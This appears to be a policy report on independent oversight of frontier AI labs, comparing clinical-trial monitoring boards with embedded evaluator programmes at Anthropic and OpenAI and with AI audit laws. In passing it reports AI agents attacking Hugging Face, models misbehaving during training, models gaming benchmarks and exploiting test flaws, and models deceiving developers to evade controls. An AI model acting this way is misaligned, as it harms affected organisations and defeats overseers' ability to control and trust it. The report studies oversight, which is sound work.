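Breast cancer and the global index had both crossed their boundaries. The boundary for breast cancer was easier to cross than those for the other diseases because breast cancer was the main safety concern from the start. The other boundaries were stricter to allow for the number of diseases the board was watching.

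The board's next meeting was about eight weeks away, so the statisticians ran an extra analysis with data up to April 30. The breast cancer score had shrunk to −2.92, still past the boundary. This was reassuring but not independent confirmation, since the two analyses shared nearly all their data. On May 31 the board unanimously recommended stopping the trial about three years early. The institute's director, who was at the meeting, accepted the recommendation.

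The result depended on a weighting the researchers had chosen years before. They expected hormones to act slowly, so they gave early events little weight in their z-scores. For cancer, an event counted fully only if it happened at least ten years after a woman joined. Without this weighting, the breast cancer score was −2.05, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the statisticians had chosen the weights after seeing the results, critics could reasonably have accused them of looking for a reason to stop.

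The same assumption was wrong for heart disease. Harm appeared early, and the weighted scores were slow to reflect it. In 1998, after another trial had reported early heart problems, the board asked for unweighted scores as well. In 2000 and 2001 it recommended telling participants about higher risks of heart disease, stroke and blood clots. None of these risks had crossed the boundary set for it, but the board's rules were advisory, so it could use its own judgment.

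### The AstraZeneca dispute of March 2021

AstraZeneca's American trial of the coronavirus vaccine it developed with Oxford had more than 32,000 participants. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), not the company, appointed the 11 members of the trial's monitoring board. The board saw the full data before AstraZeneca did.

The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021) describes the board's letter to the company, which the Washington Post had obtained. Data up to February 17 showed the vaccine was 79% effective, but the board considered this figure unstable because many possible cases still needed checking. Data up to March 16 gave 75%, and the board "strongly recommended" that AstraZeneca resolve another 33 possible cases, which could have lowered the figure to 69%.

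On Monday, March 22, AstraZeneca announced 79% efficacy for its vaccine. Late that day the board complained to the company and to two federal bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and BARDA, which funds vaccine development. NIAID then published the concern that AstraZeneca "may have included outdated information", in a statement reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*.

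AstraZeneca's executives disagreed. People familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg Businessweek that the board had approved the February analysis the previous Friday and had advised the company to make sure the unchecked cases wouldn't change the result much. The company's team had looked at those cases and expected them to have a negligible effect. The executives were also upset that nobody had raised the complaint with them before it became public.

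Staff then checked 49 more cases in two days, a job that normally takes weeks. On March 25, the University of Oxford (2021) reported the new result of 76% effectiveness, based on 190 cases.

AstraZeneca was right that the newer data barely changed the result. But the board had warned the company that the figure might fall, and the announcement didn't mention this. The board's correction probably did some harm too, since it cast doubt on a useful vaccine during a pandemic. One of the vaccine's Oxford developers called the board's behaviour "extraordinary". David DeMets, a statistician who had served on such committees for nearly fifty years, said they very rarely challenge a press release.

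The case is useful for AI because the board's complaint quickly reached people outside the sponsor. The board told officials on the day of the announcement, and the public had a better number three days later. By contrast, nearly twelve weeks passed between Anthropic's report and METR's published objection that "less than two" was a poor description of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

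The board had three advantages that AI evaluators often lack. It had already seen the newer data, the company hadn't appointed it, and it could alert officials who were already involved in the trial. It also didn't have to decide whether to go public, since NIAID made that decision. An evaluator's agreement could similarly name a government body that the evaluator may alert if a developer's public statements conflict with the evidence.

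### Weaknesses of the model

Most committees are less independent than AstraZeneca's. According to the FDA draft, the sponsor or the trial's steering committee generally appoints the members, and the sponsor should vet them for conflicts of interest. A member who hopes to serve again therefore has some reason to please the sponsor, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Very strict conflict rules can exclude the researchers who know most about a treatment, because they have often worked with the companies that develop it. For this reason, the FDA accepts some contact between the committee and the sponsor's people, but wants limits on what they may see and discuss.

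The committee can only recommend, and the sponsor makes the final decision. According to the University of Washington slides, sponsors almost always accept its recommendations. This is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, since the most common recommendation is to continue as planned.

In November 2003 the board of the Women's Health Initiative could not agree on whether to continue a second trial, in which 10,739 women took either oestrogen alone or a placebo. The score for stroke was −2.54, close to its boundary of −2.79, but the global index was neutral. The sponsor set up a separate committee to review the results, and stopped the trial in February 2004. Anderson and colleagues attribute the decision to the higher risk of stroke and the lack of any benefit for the heart. Here the sponsor was more cautious than its board, but a company could use the same power to look for a committee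 that would let it continue.

Regulation makes up for some of these weaknesses. If a committee's recommendation suggests that a drug is causing serious unexpected harm, the sponsor must investigate and may have to report the harm to the FDA. The FDA can also ask to meet the committee during the trial or ask for the committee's records afterward. An AI developer that rejects an evaluator's advice usually faces no such questions from a regulator.

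### Continuing access without residence

A monitoring committee has access to the data throughout the trial but very little social contact with the sponsor's staff. Its members have jobs elsewhere and see the staff a few times a year, so they have fewer chances to befriend them or adopt their point of view. Banking regulators have tried to create similar distance by rotating examiners or moving them to shared offices.

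The committee can keep its distance from the trial because the statistician who prepares its reports has to know the trial in detail. Under the FDA draft, that statistician should have no say in changing the trial. An AI evaluation could divide the work in the same way. Embedded evaluators would collect test results, incident records and changes to models' permissions, and a committee of people who never work at the developer would interpret them. The embedded evaluators could still be captured by the developer and leave things out, so the committee would need the right to ask for raw records and question staff directly.

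Blinding would be hard to copy in AI evaluation, because a developer produces most of the evidence about its own models and sees it first. Evaluators could keep their test questions and early results secret from the developer, but not the developer's own incidents. A distant committee would also gain less tacit knowledge than people on site. That gap matters less in a trial, because the protocol has already defined the main outcomes.

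Two meetings a year would be too few. If results take a month to prepare and the committee meets every six months, its evidence is four months old on average, and METR's time horizons nearly double in that time. The FDA recognises a similar problem in short trials, which can finish before a committee has time to act. It suggests, among other options, pausing before each dose increase so that the committee can review the data. For AI, the equivalent would be a pause before a developer gives an internal model broader permissions.

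## Standing evaluator programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as an employee. By early December, Anthropic had given a METR team access with no end date, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations for narrower assessments. Neither programme has run long enough to judge by its results, but many of the terms are public.

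### The promises

Dario Amodei made his promise in an essay calling for slowing, or "pacing", the development of AI. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the plan, in which every frontier developer would first give independent evaluators permanent access. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards that limit how fast they move, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, perhaps starting with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Starting with evaluators makes sense, because a promise to slow down means little if competitors can't check it.

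Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, with immediate effect. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Their job would involve much more than testing models at release. Amodei, quoted by SE Gyges, describes it as verifying that the company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models.

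Amodei was under some pressure at the time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic that week and publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and several current employees had supported him. Such pressure may fade before a permanent team has much to report.

Sam Altman of OpenAI responded the same day with a pledge that Mowshowitz describes as a promise to do the same as Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues say both Altman and Amodei promised employee-like access, but mention an ongoing arrangement only in Amodei's case. They add that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for the idea, which commits them to much less.

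Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could probably keep the pledge, as described, with ordinary pre-deployment evaluations.

### What each company has set up

Anthropic's first agreement was with Accenture, on September 18. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic said that many details of embedded evaluation were still unsettled, and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

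METR's access followed on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. These terms are better for METR than the older ones, under which Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to review Anthropic's misalignment report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, which METR published on October 20.

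Anthropic also counts SecureBio among its evaluators and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

OpenAI signed its four agreements on November 16, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and gave each organisation its own task. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
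- Strong tests and attacks do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run, which gives it more freedom than it had in its Hugging Face investigation, where it had seven agreed questions. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on another assessment of the company's monitoring.

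Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug and improve training. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but the public can't rely on it as an independent check as it might on Apollo's.

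| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR (six people), Accenture, SecureBio | Apollo Research (six people), Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
| Scope | Risk assessments by METR; tests of models, alignment and safeguards by Accenture | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, with a separate task for each evaluator |
| Duration | Ongoing for METR; five-year investment plan with Accenture | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce; unclear for Goodfire and METR |
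| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task |
| Payment | Anthropic pays Accenture, fee undisclosed; donors support METR | Unclear |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, with no company veto | Two reports from Apollo; some findings from Goodfire |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions from Apollo, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
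| Escalation of serious findings | Unclear | Unclear |

Six people on four-month fixed stays at OpenAI provide 24 person-months of labour, about 35 times as much as METR's first three-week stay at Anthropic. METR's six-person team at Anthropic would exceed that total after four months if everyone worked there full time. That team is still smaller than the smallest one the New York Fed assigned to any of its largest companies in 2014, which had the equivalent of eight full-time staff, plus visiting specialists.

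### The GovAI design

Charnock and most of his co-authors work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their September 2026 paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, came out before most of these agreements and gives a detailed standard to compare them with.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to cover at least three subjects: how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, how it limits what the agents can do, and whether models stay aligned throughout training and use. Evaluators would examine live systems, talk to staff and read internal documents, then compare what they learned from each. They might, for example, ask alignment researchers whether they expect current techniques to keep working for the next three, six and twelve months. If the answer was no, they would ask whether replacements were likely to be ready, which a company is unlikely to have answered frankly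 in writing.

They argue for continuous access partly because the alternatives have problems. Evaluators with a fixed deadline may drop an unexpected finding because following it up would delay the planned work. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may pick a time when it expects good results, and if visits follow a known schedule, its staff can tidy up beforehand. A permanent team also has its contracts, equipment and permissions in place when an accident happens.

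Charnock and colleagues discuss several less demanding solutions to some of these problems. A visit could last until evaluators had completed an agreed set of tests. Evaluators could also make unannounced checks, as inspectors do at food and drug factories, although a developer would struggle to arrange security and supervision without notice.

Charnock and colleagues also cite industries that already have permanent inspectors. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and a slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present. These examples show that industries can operate under constant inspection, but not how much better it works than frequent visits. The inspectors also have legal powers that METR and Apollo lack.

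### The costs of the design

Continuous assessment occupies staff at both the developer and the evaluation organisation for as long as it lasts. A developer has to vet evaluators, equip them and supervise their access to sensitive systems. Evaluation organisations, which have few qualified people, may have to take them away from pre-release testing and research. Spending months or years at one company could also make evaluators less independent. To counter this, Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer should periodically review the findings.

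Giving evaluators a company's internal documents also creates a legal risk, because a court may then be able to demand them. This happened to Capital One, an American bank, when a judge ordered it to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach.

Charnock and colleagues mention one remedy that seems to merit caution, an exit clause that could let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings, as companies could from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. Such a clause may be worth accepting if a developer won't join a first pilot without it, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a permanent programme.

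### Reports, redaction and escalation

Under the GovAI design, evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They could ask for anything else they needed, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing.

The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, covering their methods, evidence and doubts, and any recommendations the company had not yet acted on. Apollo's two reports from a four-month stay would roughly match that pace if they come out promptly. Anthropic has said that METR will publish its results, but not how often.

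The developer would see each report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. It couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether the missing material mattered to their conclusions. As written, Apollo's terms at OpenAI are fairly close to this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. The separate restriction on what Apollo learns from talking to staff is much stricter.

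Anthropic had broader redaction rights in METR's November assessment of AI-assisted research, covering any non-public information. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Amodei had promised publication without editorial control, but a company that can remove most of the best evidence still has a lot of control over how convincing a report is.

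For serious findings, Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior employee responsible for safety be accountable for reviewing every recommendation. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepted and how it would carry them out, with regular updates. As the practice matures, evaluators would also take the worst unresolved problems to a government body.

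The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and set out minimum conditions for making them credible. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and OpenMined, which develops ways to study sensitive data without copying it, have focused more on technical priorities and methods for pilots. Transluce's proposals include checking whether training rewards models for exploiting flaws in their tests, and whether it makes their written reasoning a less reliable sign of what they are doing. These proposals fit together reasonably well, because an assessment needs credible terms as well as good technical methods and a choice of which tests to run.

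### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements because the company signed them voluntarily and chose credible partners. But he argues that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible, but didn't mention the pledge. He takes the omission as a sign that the company may be retreating from that stronger promise. He also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

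Mowshowitz seems to be right about access. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. If METR found evidence there of a problem in another run, it might have to negotiate before investigating. Avoiding such negotiations is one of the main reasons to give evaluators the same access as an employee.

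Whether the programme lasts as long as Altman promised depends on what he meant, and it isn't clear that he meant permanent access. OpenAI also calls this a first phase, and there are sensible reasons to begin with specific questions. Four organisations with different methods may learn more in a few months than one team with a vague assignment. If Apollo's stay began in mid-November, it will end in mid-March 2027. What OpenAI offers its evaluators after that will be better evidence of its intentions than the wording of the November announcement.

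### Money and independence

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture conflicts somewhat with that principle. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

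The size of the payment is probably not the main problem. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. Accenture's annual revenue is roughly $70 billion, so even if it received the entire sum, Anthropic would account for about 0.3% of its revenue, far below the 10% or 15% from one client that worries financial auditors.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is more troubling. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps large organisations adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and the companies would sell products together. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, their colleagues would have a harder time selling it. Faculty could keep its evaluators separate from the sales teams, and Accenture would damage its reputation by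 approving a model that later caused a disaster. Even so, an evaluator with no stake in Claude's commercial success would be more credible.

METR relies on donors, but it says AI companies have also given it free access and tokens for their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that withdrew this support after a disagreement could therefore make all of this work harder.

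SE Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic in other ways. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. SE Gyges doubts that METR would pass the independence rules for accountants, who couldn't normally audit people they had lived with or dated. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw whatever authority METR has. On that view, Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is misleading.

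Anthropic does have the authority to expel METR, but because Amodei made the promise in public, doing so would attract unwelcome attention in a way that a company's silent exit from the *Frontier Risk Report* would not. Anthropic could restrict METR less visibly by answering questions slowly or interpreting its agreement narrowly. METR could make that harder by regularly publishing a list of the requests Anthropic had refused or delayed.

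### Too few evaluators

METR is part of both programmes, and it also tests models before release and reviews developers' risk reports. Working at both companies lets it compare them, which was one of the strengths of New York's bank supervisors. It also means that METR's blind spots, or a single dispute over terms, could affect outside scrutiny at two leading developers at once.

More money should eventually produce more evaluators, and Accenture can hire on a scale that a nonprofit can't. But money won't quickly produce people who know how evaluations of frontier models go wrong. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in comments cited by EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would also ease the shortage, since less experienced staff could run them.

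Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, worries that discussion of "auditing" has moved faster than the science. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to game the benchmark. Companies also don't usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants more of the evidence to be public so that others can judge it.

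Anthropic, by contrast, wants evaluators to see sensitive evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions, because publishing some of that evidence could harm it commercially or help malicious people. This works best when experts who see the evidence agree on what it means. In the November assessment, researchers at METR and Anthropic were both very uncertain about the redacted evidence, so it would have been useful for more people to read it.

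Apollo's four claims partly answer Cotra's objection because they are specific enough to test. A single clear case would refute the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but confirming it is much harder. If Apollo read n randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts, it could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean transcripts, the limit would be about 0.03%, which would still allow for 30,000 attempts in a collection of 100 million, even if Apollo recognised every attempt it read. A targeted search would probably find rare cases faster, but finding none that way doesn't give a comparable limit.

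### Security and what staff will say

A developer that gives outside evaluators access puts more of its secrets at risk, because attackers can target the evaluators. According to METR (2026), in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

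To limit what it could leak, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Working on site can reduce the risk further, because evaluators use the developer's computers and sensitive material need never leave the company. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. With a strict enough rule, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can join a rival immediately.

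Some of the other precautions they discuss would weaken the evaluation. Developers could log what evaluators do, supervise them, and keep them physically apart from teams outside the agreed scope. This would protect secrets but also stop evaluators from hearing unplanned remarks that lead to important findings. Engineers may also say less to an escorted visitor. A better compromise would be to strictly control what evaluators can copy or take away, but let them talk to staff fairly freely.

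Employees may also keep quiet for their own reasons. On October 9, five weeks before the new agreements, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

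The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. A company can reasonably punish an employee who ignores its rules on confidential information, even if the information goes to a trusted evaluator. But the researchers' colleagues don't know exactly which disclosures were allowed either, and the safest response for them is to tell evaluators less. That would be a serious loss for a programme that depends on conversations with staff, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

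OpenAI and its evaluators could reduce the damage by telling every employee in writing what they may discuss and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Apollo could also ask staff for leads in private, then look for evidence in logs or documents. Its agreement already lets it publish findings it can establish independently.

### How the terms compare with banks and trials

In both programmes, the developer appoints the evaluators, who also lack a bank examiner's legal powers. Under Gujarat's new system, companies did not appoint their own auditors, and AstraZeneca did not appoint its monitoring board. An AI developer could adopt a modest version of this by letting an outside body choose from a list of qualified evaluators.

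The programmes do better at involving more than one organisation. If METR and Accenture both assessed the same safeguard at Anthropic without seeing each other's drafts, a large difference between their findings might expose a captured or careless evaluator. At OpenAI, each organisation has a separate assignment, so there may be fewer overlapping findings to compare.

Apollo's four claims would also make it fairly easy to set rules in advance, as trial committees do. For instance, OpenAI could promise to pause a training run or remove some of a model's permissions if one of the claims proved false.

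### Effects on decisions so far

Most documented effects of METR's work predate the new programmes. The main examples at Anthropic are the repair during the March visit and the changes to a risk report after METR's criticism in May. METR's November assessment gave the public better information about AI-assisted research at Anthropic, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic changed a model, a safeguard or a release date because of it.

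The incidents of summer 2026 had a more obvious effect on OpenAI and Anthropic than any evaluator's finding has had. Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after models repeatedly misbehaved. In a statement quoted by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

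Evaluators with lasting access should be able to investigate accidents faster and notice when an old fix stops working. A year of reports from Anthropic would provide a first test of both expectations. Verifying a slowdown, which was Amodei's original reason for wanting evaluators, is further off. METR's team can check the pace of work only where it has access, and a company is unlikely to slow down for long unless it can trust what evaluators report about its competitors.

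## How often laws and policy proposals require outside review

None of the main AI rules in Europe, California or Illinois requires developers to host outside evaluators continuously. The European Union expects outside evaluation of the most capable models, Illinois will require a yearly audit, and California mostly relies on companies to report on themselves. Several proposals go further, but they differ at least as much on reviewers' powers as on how often reviewers should work.

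### The rules in Europe, California and Illinois

The European code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote a clause under which signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with some exceptions. The developer still writes the overall report on each model and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also demand access to a model, fine the developer and restrict the model's sale.

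California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Illinois uses the same thresholds in SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which the governor signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law also requires audits, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement.

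| | EU code and AI Act | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Company self-reporting | Report on each model, updated after material changes and normally every six months for the most capable models | Report with each new model; summary of internal-use risk every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" | Much the same as California |
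| Outside review | Evaluation of each model, with exceptions | None required | Yearly audit of compliance |
| What outsiders may see | "Appropriate" access to the model | Nothing by right | All materials "reasonably necessary", unredacted |
| Who gets the result | The AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services gets the internal-use summaries; the public gets the model reports | The developer gets the full audit; the state and the public get a redacted copy |
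| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's three-month interval is a default, and a company can choose a different schedule by telling the state in writing. The company must also disclose how far it involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model, but apparently it can lawfully involve none. An earlier version of the bill included a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, which legislators removed, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and made the internal-use summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

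*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the California approach as a way to collect evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. Companies know most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives the state some means of checking their claims. The report also calls on the state to strengthen outside evaluation, the weakest part of that design. One of the report's 13 writers has since joined the California office that receives the summaries, and another has joined Anthropic. Those moves are legitimate, but they show how few experts companies, regulators and evaluators have to share.

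California's governor signed two bills on outside AI auditing in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the California State Senate describes participation as voluntary. The other bill creates a state registry of AI auditors. Together they may increase the number of qualified auditors, but developers don't have to hire one.

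### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework and the law's other rules on such frameworks. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the models are safe, so a developer with a vague or undemanding framework could pass fairly easily. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain any material departures from the rules. This could reveal some of the gaps between written procedures and daily practice that METR looked for during its visits.

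Yearly audits may suit management procedures that change slowly. But a developer could weaken its monitoring of internal agents a month after an audit, and the auditor might not find out for most of a year.

The developer chooses the auditor and may pay for the work, but can't make payment depend on the result. Neither side may have a "financial interest" in the other. The act doesn't define that term, and a court may have to decide whether it covers an arrangement like Accenture's joint business with Anthropic. If the term does cover it, Accenture could keep evaluating Anthropic voluntarily but couldn't perform the legally required audit.

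Developers can also require auditors to read sensitive documents on company premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. These are sensible protections for trade secrets, but a hostile company could use them to slow an audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. The state can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still redact trade secrets, so the auditor may know considerably more than the officials who are supposed to act on the audit.

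Both states also require companies to report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. The narrow definition covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception. A state that waited for these reports before sending in investigators could miss incidents as serious as that attack.

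### Private audits with graded assurance

Brundage and colleagues want a market of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move fast enough. They propose grading each audit by how much confidence it justifies, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, the best practice as of January 2026, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way.

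The levels measure confidence rather than how often audits happen, so a company could have a thorough AAL-2 audit once and then change its systems completely. Brundage and colleagues address this by having auditors list the assumptions behind each finding. If an assumption stops being true, the finding lapses. Under this rule, findings about GPT-5.6 Sol could have lapsed when OpenAI changed the model in August 2026. This approach costs much less than keeping a team at the company, but it works only if someone tells the auditor about the change or an automated check detects it.

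Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, to stop audits from becoming a formality. The government would have final approval over the nonprofit's standards. They also suggest that governments require audits of their AI suppliers. This could put commercial pressure on developers without a general law, though less on those that do little business with governments.

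### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal published that June, would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, or more often if progress accelerated. Developers would also regularly have an independent evaluator read the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models, question the company and publish a review. METR already reviews Anthropic's risk reports in much the same way, but the law would require such reviews for every large developer.

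Anthropic also suggested ways to give the reviews legal force. A government agency could act if an evaluator was unqualified, had too little time or access, or found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first and bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

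That last restriction would prevent the agency from acting on its own judgment, so a lenient evaluator could protect a dangerous model. Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for such an evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Random assignment was also part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. It seems close to essential here, though Anthropic offers it only as an option.

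Anthropic's chief executive has since asked for more. In June, Amodei compared AI regulation to American aviation regulation and said the government should be able to block or reverse unsafe releases. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, sets out five principles for legislation. They include a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and employee-like access for embedded evaluators at every frontier company, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as releases. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, thinks parts of the plan come close to a licence to train.

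Another principle is a "speed limit" on using new models to build better ones. Anthropic has already adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model before using it for research aimed at improving its successors. Outside evaluators could test the model during that time, but the wait is shorter than the 20 business days the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

Responding to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position may prefer rules that it already follows and that its competitors would find expensive. The objection is a good reason to check each proposal for such an advantage, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong. Amodei agrees that the public shouldn't trust self-regulation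 as a complete solution, and the new powers would apply to Anthropic too.

It is unclear whether Congress will adopt any of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University quoted by Stanton, expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation. If a federal law does pass, Illinois will let developers follow it instead of SB 315, provided that the federal audits are at least roughly as strict.

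### Supervisors with discretion

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills (2025) prefers government supervisors to private auditors. These supervisors would have a legal right to gather information and broad discretion over how to act on it. Wills supports supervision only if it can achieve the regulator's goal, no other kind of regulation can, and the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion.

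Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. The argument depends heavily on the claim that nothing else would work, but one of the main alternatives, Illinois's audits, is untested because the audits won't start until 2028. A reasonable reply is that fixed rules go out of date quickly when the technology changes every few months, and an official with discretion can ask about a risk that legislators had never heard of.

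*Dedicated continuous supervision* is a more demanding version of the idea. Each company gets its own team, which receives frequent reports, meets staff regularly and investigates whenever something looks wrong. The team doesn't have to work at the company. It would normally start by checking how the company manages risk, then look more closely if needed, for example by trying to repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result.

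Supporters of continuous supervision argue that companies can't easily prepare for a supervisor who may ask for anything at any time, and that AI companies are too complicated for a newcomer to understand quickly. Banking and nuclear power have dedicated supervisors for similar reasons, though political reactions to disasters also shaped those systems.

### When a developer refuses or ignores an evaluator

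One way to judge whether authority matters more than frequency is to imagine a developer that stops cooperating.

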